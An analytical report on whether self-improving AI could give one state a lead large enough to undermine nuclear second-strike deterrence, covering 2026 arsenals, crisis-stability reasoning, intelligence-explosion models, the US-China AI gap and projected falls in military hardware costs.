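# Could self-improving AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

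## Assured retaliation and the argument that AI could end it

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening nuclear punishment. Between two nuclear-armed states, the threat works only if the means of carrying it out would survive the attack. A state that could destroy its rival's whole arsenal at the start of a war would not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Strategists therefore care less about the size of a state's arsenal than about its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have that capability, each can devastate the other no matter who fires first. Strategists have called this situation mutual assured destruction since the 1960s.

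Some analysts now argue that artificial intelligence could end assured retaliation. They are mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster or better. The first state to start this process might gain a large enough technological lead to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or to shoot down whatever survived. Other analysts expect physical limits and the rival's countermeasures to keep retaliation assured.

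### Why retaliation deters, and what protects it

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that a first strike would be suicidal so long as each nuclear power can credibly promise unacceptable damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that disputes between nuclear powers therefore go to the side with more resolve, and superior wealth or weaponry counts for less than it otherwise would. He put the US economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia far on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Because assured retaliation limits what a stronger state can extract from a weaker one, its loss would matter even if nobody ever fired a nuclear weapon.

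How many weapons must survive a first strike is a matter of judgement. The Pentagon put China's whole stockpile in the low 200s of warheads as recently as 2020, and China had relied on an arsenal of about that size for decades. States protect their weapons by spreading them across launchers that fail in different ways.

Silos are the easiest launchers to find and among the hardest to destroy. Satellites can photograph them, so they rely on concrete and steel for protection, and an attacker needs almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that silo missiles also react fastest and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. The United States deploys about 400 of them, all on high alert and ready to fire within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization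 Programs*. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping the silos, warns that without them an enemy could destroy American bombers and docked submarines with relatively few weapons. Submarines at sea, unlike those in port, would still survive such an attack. Silos mainly add to deterrence by forcing an attacker to use at least one accurate warhead on each.

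Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. An attacker can easily destroy one if it knows where the launcher is, but it is hard to keep track of one for long enough to strike. Russia and China have mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy attributed this to politics, since Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways.

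Analysts trust submarines more than any other launcher. A submarine on patrol can stay submerged for months in an ocean that blocks radar and muffles sound. Submarines are vulnerable in port, or at sea once an enemy has found them.

Bombers survive an attack by taking off in time, and a leader can still recall them afterwards. They are easy to destroy while parked. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked five Russian air bases with drones. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed from satellite images that the attack destroyed seven Tu-95 heavy bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. But Russia keeps only about 200 of its roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads at bomber bases, so the raid did little to reduce its ability to retaliate.

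An attacker has to defeat all of these launchers within the same few minutes, because any it leaves for later can fire. It also has to defeat them before the defender can launch. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state retaliates when its sensors detect an attack, before any warhead has landed, so the attacker's missiles arrive at empty silos. Russia's published 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, or to actions against infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. An attempt to disable Russian command networks before a strike could therefore meet the second condition.

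Suppose ten submarines are at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 per cent, even without counting missiles on trucks or in silos. But the outcomes may not be independent, because a single new method of detection could expose every boat of the same type at once. AI interests people who think about first strikes because of the hope that it could produce such a breakthrough.

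### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The breakdown by country comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page that now gives estimates for 2026.

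| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | up to 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The American figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 bombs at European bases, and the Indian figure is India's stockpile minus the warheads it keeps in storage. The SIPRI and Federation totals match, but the same analysts compile both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of these governments publish nothing about their stockpiles. The New START treaty, which had required Russia and the United States to exchange data, expired in February 2026.

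The number of submarines at sea is a better measure of the ability to retaliate than the size of the stockpile, but there is little public evidence on it. The United States has 14 missile submarines, and the 12 that are normally operational carry around 1,000 warheads in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An older post by the Federation of American Scientists estimated that about ten were at sea at any given time, four or five of them in position to launch within 15 minutes of an order. The post was written before China's missile submarines were operational, so deployments may have changed since.

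Russia has 13 ballistic missile submarines. Army Recognition's *Russia deploys two thirds of its nuclear submarine force in Arctic*, a trade-press article, estimates that one to three are on patrol at any time. *Russian SSBN Fleet* (Kristensen, 2013), using US naval intelligence records, reports five patrols in 2012, barely enough to keep one submarine at sea throughout the year. The trade-press estimate would match that level or modestly exceed it.

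China has six ballistic missile submarines. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, take this to mean that at least one submarine is at sea intermittently. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port, four at the naval base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. US officials have said privately that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it, and China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers.

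These differences give China the most reason, of the three largest nuclear powers, to worry about a rival with a large technological lead. A single American submarine that an attacker missed would carry about 80 warheads at the treaty-era loading, and Winter-Levy puts its capacity at as many as 200. A Russian submarine would carry about 64. A Chinese submarine has 12 missiles and is noisy by American and Russian standards. From the Bohai Sea, its newest missile reaches only the north-western part of the continental United States. On some days, China might have no such submarine at sea. It therefore relies for retaliation on missiles carried by trucks and, increasingly, on missiles in silos. It is building about 350 new silos, more than Russia operates. Kristensen and colleagues suggest several probable motives, including protecting the force against a first strike and getting past missile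 defences.

### First strikes and stability

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state has nuclear primacy if it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Primacy does not require a perfect strike. Lalwani listed three ways to undermine a second-strike capability: destroying the whole arsenal in what strategists call a splendid first strike, disabling the command and communication networks that carry a launch order, or building missile defences good enough that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible. An attacker could combine these methods. With better interceptors, for example, it could succeed with a less thorough strike.

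Primacy is a fact about weapons. Whether it leads to war depends partly on what each side expects of the other, and strategists use the term crisis stability for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. A stripped-down calculation shows how counterforce weapons bear on it. Let p be the chance, in one government's eyes, that its rival is about to attack. Let S be the harm it would suffer if struck first, and F the harm it would suffer from retaliation if it struck first itself. Waiting has an expected cost of p × S, striking has a cost of F, and so striking looks better when

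p > F / S.

If both sides have a secure second strike, a government that strikes first would suffer nearly as much damage as if it were struck first, so it would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. If new weapons cut the damage it would suffer after striking first to a fifth of the damage from being struck first, a 20 per cent suspicion of attack is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, see that its enemy now has a reason to strike early, and may ready its own forces, which raises the suspicion of attack further. The calculation leaves out conscience, allies, the chance that the crisis passes and, above all, the attacker's doubt about how much damage retaliation would do, which nobody can measure before striking.

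Arms-race stability, which concerns years rather than hours, exists when neither side feels pressed to build more weapons because doing so would bring no important advantage. It depends heavily on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A state defending itself against missiles would have to spend ten times as much as its attacker, so it has good reason not to start. If the interceptor cost $100,000, building defenses would be worthwhile.

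A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq was still years from being able to build a weapon. Pimpale calls a disarming first strike "preemptive" whatever its motive. Under the stricter definitions, a leading state that struck to exploit its primacy would be attacking neither pre-emptively nor preventively, and a lagging state that bombed the leader's data centres to stop it from gaining primacy would be attacking preventively.

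### How the argument developed

The claim that technology was eroding assured retaliation is older than the current interest in AI, and two papers by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made it without relying on an AI breakthrough. *The End of MAD?* (2006) argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, and supported the claim with a model of a surprise attack on Russia's forces. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argued more broadly that accurate missiles were defeating hardened silos and better sensors were defeating concealment, so every nuclear state would have to work harder to keep its weapons safe.

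In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research institute, focused on AI in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists and looked ahead to 2040. The specialists disagreed. Some thought AI could help a state track and target mobile missiles, while others thought better information might make leaders calmer. Geist and Lohn concluded that what rivals believe about an AI system could matter as much as what it can do.

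Geist and Lohn wrote mostly about AI that helps track an enemy's weapons or that leaders trust for advice on whether to escalate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang focused on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human experts in nearly every intellectual field. They argued that a state with sole control of it might acquire weapons that cancel its rivals' deterrents, and that the rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it got that far.

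In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani approached the question from the perspective of nuclear strategy. They took seriously the possibility that AI could end assured retaliation, but were sceptical of it. In the interview, Winter-Levy compared finding submarines to searching for needles designed to be hard to find, all of which must be found at once. He also expected the targeted state to respond with countermeasures such as decoys and jamming. Both allowed for an exception. Lalwani said the calculation could change if AI progressed too fast for a rival to respond.

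In June 2026, Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, based the argument on a more ordinary mechanism, cheaper military hardware. He lists six things an attacker must achieve: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept the surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo on nuclear use. He contends that deterrence has held because achieving all six has been too expensive, and that none is physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI that automates engineering and office work could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, even without progress in robotics. The leader in AI could then afford satellite constellations, underwater drones and interceptors in quantities its rival could not match.

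This version of the argument improves on its predecessors because it requires no undiscovered physics. It is also easier to attack, because critics can check its claims about costs against company accounts and factory schedules. And it assumes that money can buy some capabilities that may not be available at any price, such as a way to follow a quiet submarine for weeks.

### Four premises

These authors emphasise different steps. Put together, the argument that self-improving AI could end assured retaliation runs as follows.

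1. Recursive self-improvement gives one state a large capabilities gap over its rivals, meaning a large difference between what the two sides' best AI systems can do at the same moment.
2. That state turns its AI lead into a military lead before its rivals adapt, whether by catching up, copying or finding countermeasures.
3. The military lead is enough to remove a rival's assured retaliation, by destroying the weapons, cutting them off from their commanders or intercepting what they launch.
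4. The leader can exploit the result, either by striking or by making a threat that the rival believes.

All four premises have to hold. If each had an even chance and the chances were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of about 6 per cent. But the chances are not independent. A gap wide enough to satisfy the first premise comfortably would also make the second and third more likely, since the leader could try more methods and the laggard would understand fewer of them. A small gap would make all three less likely. Much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons is therefore about how fast and how far AI will improve itself, a subject on which nuclear strategists have no special authority. Winter-Levy complained that AI experts, in turn, know the technology but are not expert in deterrence.

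Some versions of the argument do not need a premise as strong as the first. Pimpale's attacker needs cheap engineering labour that its rival lacks, for as long as it takes to build and launch the hardware. A runaway process would provide that, but a steady lead of several years might too. Deterrence could still be at risk if the first premise were false. Lieber and Press based their conclusions about vulnerable arsenals on accuracy and sensors alone, and both continue to improve with or without self-improving AI.

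The fourth premise also needs support. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even if the system were right, the president would have to believe it, when one mistake could lead to the loss of several cities and no rehearsal is possible. Threatening a strike requires less of the leader than launching one, but the rival has to believe that the leader trusts the system.

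### The argument from fear

A second argument, which does not depend on these premises, is that a state may act dangerously because it expects to lose its second-strike capability, whether or not it ever would. Pimpale closes by arguing that if major powers come to believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have incentives to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, contest one another's satellites and target the data centres and chip factories behind a rival's lead. Most of these steps shorten the time for a decision or give the other side a grievance, and they can begin years before anyone has built an interceptor.

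Governments already behave somewhat like this. Kristensen and colleagues trace part of Russia's nuclear modernisation to its leaders' long-held conviction that American missile defence is a real future risk to Russian retaliation. China probably began building its silos partly because of missile defences, although the present American system is not intended to stop Chinese missiles. Both states have spent heavily against a danger that lies mostly in the future, but they have responded by building weapons and have not attacked anyone to prevent it. Their record is therefore good evidence that fear feeds an arms race, but much weaker evidence that it leads to war.

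The AI case might go worse because building more missiles reassures a worried state only if its rival cannot neutralise them cheaply, and a large AI lead is supposed to make neutralising them cheap. The lagging state could instead try to undermine the lead by attacking supply chains, training data or, at the extreme, data centres. Pimpale thinks this can work only before the leader has trained the systems that matter. A government that accepted his reasoning would have to decide, on the basis of a forecast, whether to attack preventively or wait, before anyone could show whether the four premises were true.

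## Would self-improving AI give one state a large and lasting lead?

The first premise holds only if automated research speeds up AI progress for the state that automates first and its rival stays behind for long enough to matter. If every major power sped up together, none would gain a lead. Economists have begun to estimate the speedup, but whether the rival stays behind depends largely on factors their models omit, such as espionage and the supply of chips.

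### When automated research speeds itself up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Progress can come only from software, meaning better training methods, better data, and models that need less computing power. Better software lets the same chips do more research. But each further improvement is harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first.

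They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

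A parameter called r captures this balance. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double the software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The software has meanwhile doubled the workforce, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings come at steady intervals. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down.

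Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and in theory progress becomes infinite in less than three months. Physical limits would stop it, but nobody knows at what level.

The evidence on r comes mostly from older kinds of software. The research group Epoch AI compared efficiency gains in image recognition with growth in the number of researchers in the field, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's researchers raised the figure to between 1 and 4 for today's AI, to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. They then cut it to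 between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing.

Those adjustments are judgements, and both outcomes fall well within the final range. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models. They find the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and want AI researchers to run experiments that test for such returns directly.

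### Would experiments run short of chips?

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a million automated researchers had no more chips for experiments than a few thousand people use today, they might spend most of their time waiting.

Forethought's researchers reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once they had the answer. Training a new system takes months, but developers could shorten this too. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

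Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies to estimate how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other (their elasticity of substitution). In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips therefore depends on how AI research works in practice, and people outside the companies can see little of that.

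The newest estimate, from October 2026, is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI. Tadepalli objects that the simple model lets a large enough crowd of weak researchers replace a brilliant one. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all (capability) from the amount of work each chip yields on those tasks (efficiency). Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the humans who do the remaining tasks hold back progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

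Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

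The best current estimate is about 50%, but it comes from a model that leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case is right, the odds are lower, though they would be higher if the supply of chips kept growing as it has until now.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

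(return to research) × (research gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the last term, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

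Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic's Claude models to see how close companies are to the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to software engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, or three fifths of what the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

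The loop appears to be strengthening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's April 2026 comparisons of research decisions, its newest model made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But these figures are the companies' own, and running more AI does not necessarily produce proportionally more progress.

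The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and improve much less at messier work. A state could then have a huge lead in AI research and a modest one in, say, designing sensors for use at sea.

### How a six-month lead becomes thirty months of progress

Even a burst of faster progress that did not sustain itself would let a state pull away, provided that its rival's burst came later. Forethought's researchers guess that full automation could cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two, making progress three to six times faster.

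In this example, two states are six months apart, and each progresses five times faster once its AI crosses some threshold of research ability. The table shows progress and the capabilities gap in months of ordinary progress. It shows the calendar lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, in real months.

| Months since the leader crossed | Leader's position relative to the threshold | Follower's position | Capabilities gap | Calendar lead |
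|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | +15 | −3 | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | +30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 12 | +60 | +30 | 30 | 6 |

When the follower crosses the threshold, the leader is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead, but the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months. Someone who looks only at the six-month calendar lead would conclude that nothing had changed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, six months of progress multiplies effective compute by about three, and 30 months multiplies it by about 300. GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, a barely coherent model from about four years earlier. Counted in doublings, the 300-fold gap in the example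 is a bit less than half the gap between those two models.

If the acceleration compounds, the gap can be much larger, but it would be brief. With r at 3 and a first doubling of one month, the leader would reach the physical limits of its hardware in under three months, before a follower six months behind had started. The follower would then reach the same limits about six months after the leader did.

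A lower ceiling has a similar effect in the slower example. If progress stops 40 months above the threshold, the leader reaches the ceiling in month 8 and the follower reaches it in month 14, closing the gap. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect such ceilings, at least for parts of the work. If software already runs at half its theoretical efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, so progress may come in spurts that stall until AI can help with something else.

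The gap can shrink even without a ceiling. If r is 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and both sides have equal hardware, the leader's software would be about 14 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower crossed the threshold. Six months later it would be a little over three times as efficient. The leader's doublings would have slowed by then, while the follower would have been making its quick early ones.

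All these cases assume that the follower speeds up as much as the leader did, but a follower with too few chips might not. If it could only double its pace after crossing the threshold, it would need 15 months to reach the level the leader had already attained, so the calendar lead would grow as well. An unequal speed-up is the most plausible way for a lead to become both large and lasting, so the supply of chips matters as much to the first premise as the value of r does.

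### The gap between the United States and China

China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. By other measures, the gap appears to be closing fast. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the shortfall in performance at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily gave a figure of around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

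These figures can all be right. Percentage gaps tend to shrink as models approach the top of a test, even if the follower takes as long as ever to match the leader's newest score. A model that gets 92 per cent is only three points behind one that gets 95, but it makes 60 per cent more mistakes. Easy tests hide the gap completely. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a trial in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of them made every function work, so the trial showed little about who was ahead. It did show a large difference in price, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 doing the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99.

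For the first premise, time is the better measure of a lead, because when research speeds up, the same number of months represents more progress. At five times the ordinary speed, a lead of six and a half months equals about 32 months of ordinary progress. But the measured lag covers only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than anyone else knew.

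The US is also not certain to be the leader. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts the US lead at seven months and thinks it could easily reverse. The longer powerful AI takes to arrive, the more China would benefit from its greater industrial capacity, which matters for building chips and powering data centres.

### What narrows a lead, and what preserves it

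The lag is shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold increase takes nearly two years. Chinese companies have made up much of the difference by using chips efficiently and learning from American companies.

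According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, instead of six or seven, if its companies could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), adopt techniques that American companies have already proved, and buy similar training material once it is cheaper. Published research, gossip, spies and smuggled chips also help.

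Much of this depends on the leader releasing its models. A company that used its best systems only for its own research would leave its rivals nothing to distil, but lose the revenue from selling those systems. If that doubled the calendar lead to 13 months, a fivefold speed-up would make that lead worth about 65 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Secrecy could therefore matter as much as the speed-up, and a state that believed it was close to automating research would have a strong reason to impose secrecy.

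Secrecy would also make theft more valuable. Suppose the follower in the example steals the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, three months after the leader crosses the threshold, and starts using them a month later. Without the theft, the gap at that point would have been 22 months of ordinary progress. With it, the gap is five months and stays there, because both states now progress at the faster pace. This assumes that the thief has enough chips to run about as many automated researchers as the leader. A thief with a sixteenth of the chips would soon fall behind again. If the thief could not improve the stolen model at all, the copy would fall another five months of ordinary progress behind the leader every month.

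Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Pimpale thinks the leading AI companies have similar abilities largely because these researchers take secrets with them, but that this could stop once governments treat the secrets as a matter of national security. That would hold China back less than it once might have, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work.

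Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can run them. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase already use Chinese models on local servers. While China is behind, publishing gives away little of strategic value. If a Chinese company took the lead and kept publishing, it would give away that lead with each release, so a Chinese government that wanted to exploit the lead would have to end the practice.

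Restrictions on chips widen the American lead. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. American companies can also buy more chips, train better models and sell more of them, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But the controls don't stop every chip, and each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so even a large advantage in chips gives a fairly modest lead in time.

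Even people who plan for a decisive lead have not settled whether these forces allow one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy paper that lists the question among the five main uncertainties for US policy. If AI spreads too easily, no state could use it to dictate terms to other states.

Pimpale's scenario of cheaper military hardware requires one state to be significantly ahead, but it does not require superintelligence. He does not say how large the lead must be, because some of the technologies he discusses would need a very large one and others might work with a small one. He expects recursive self-improvement to widen any lead a country already has.

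His scenario does need time, because he estimates that the leader would take two to five years to turn a large enough AI lead into the ability to strike. A lead that lasted less than a year would end before the hardware was ready. The lead would have to last despite theft, imitation and the follower's own acceleration, which is easiest to imagine if the leader has far more chips and keeps its best models secret. The United States has the chips, but so far neither country has kept its rival from learning, and the measured lead is still about half a year.

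## Would an AI lead become a military lead before rivals adapt?

For the second premise to hold, the leading state must build something with its better AI before the rival catches up or finds a defence. Pimpale gives the most detailed account of how that could happen, in which the price of military hardware falls tenfold. A lower price would not ensure that the hardware arrived in time, and most of the doubts about the premise concern timing.

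### Where the savings would come from

Most of what an attacker would need is aerospace equipment: missiles, satellites and interceptors. Pimpale argues that this industry depends heavily on office work. He cites an index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. His best example is the star tracker, which satellites use to measure which way they are pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and qualification testing, because the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. Defence work also involves more paperwork and requires workers with security clearances, who are fewer and better paid, whereas a government would have to clear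 an AI only once.

He does not claim that AI can do all this yet. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he describes current systems as poor at visual and physical reasoning, which makes automated mechanical design more speculative than automated programming. He attributes this weakness to a shortage of training data, which he expects AI companies to fix once the work becomes valuable.

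Pimpale estimates the possible savings from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is "cost of revenues", roughly the cost of making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, only this last cost would remain, and the companies' total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To cut total costs to a tenth of their present level, they would also have to make production and launches three to five times cheaper.

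Some of that is plausible, because production costs include the salaries of manufacturing and quality engineers, and parts suppliers have design costs of their own. But production also includes welding, assembly and materials, and part of the research budget pays for propellant and test facilities, which AI cannot supply. Without large savings on the factory floor, these accounts support at most a threefold cut.

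They may also overstate what an attacker would save, because a buyer pays for design once, however many units it orders. If a hypothetical component needs $10 million of design and testing, plus $5,000 of parts and labour per unit, each unit costs $105,000 in an order of 100 but $6,000 in an order of 10,000. The larger order cuts the unit cost more than seventeenfold without any AI, and AI that made the design and testing ten times cheaper would save only another $900 a unit. An attacker that wanted tens of thousands of satellites and interceptors would get much of its saving from the size of the order, and so would any other state rich enough to place an order that large.

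Much of the fall in cost that Pimpale forecasts does not come from AI. He expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to about $3 million, roughly 23-fold. But he also thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of the present price, so AI would account for about a sixfold cut. Each interceptor sits in a silo that costs $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to reduce that cost much, because the money goes on manual labour and materials. With the silo included, the cost falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He suggests grouping interceptors to spread the cost of construction. If ten shared the cost of one silo, each would cost about $5 million with its share included.

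He guesses that the price of interceptors in orbit could fall from between $0.9 million and $1.5 million each to between $50,000 and $200,000, partly through mass production. He also assumes that reusable rockets will cut the cost of reaching orbit from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. That sixteenfold saving would help his scheme as much as anything AI contributes, and it could happen without a lead in AI.

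### Would a tenfold saving reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

Pimpale forecasts a tenfold saving, but in his illustration the price of an interceptor for a $1 million missile falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The table shows how much the defender would have to spend to stop each dollar's worth of missiles, generously assuming that one interceptor always stops one missile.

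| Fall in interceptor cost | Interceptor price | Spending per dollar of missiles | Same, if the rival's missiles also halve in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 | $20 |
| Threefold | $3.3 million | $3.30 | $6.70 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1 | $2 |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Cost parity between interceptors and missiles would still be a large change. A state with twice its rival's budget could match every new missile and have money left over, which it cannot do when interception costs ten times as much as the missile. But neither side would have a cost advantage at parity. Pimpale's stronger claim, that the lagging state would ruin itself by building more missiles, holds only if the saving is much bigger or interceptors start closer to parity than in his example.

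It also depends on the rival's costs not falling. A state six months behind in AI would have engineering software nearly as good as the leader's was six months earlier, and could use it to make missiles, decoys and silos cheaper. Silo costs would fall least, for the reason Pimpale gives. Missiles would benefit from the same automated design work as interceptors.

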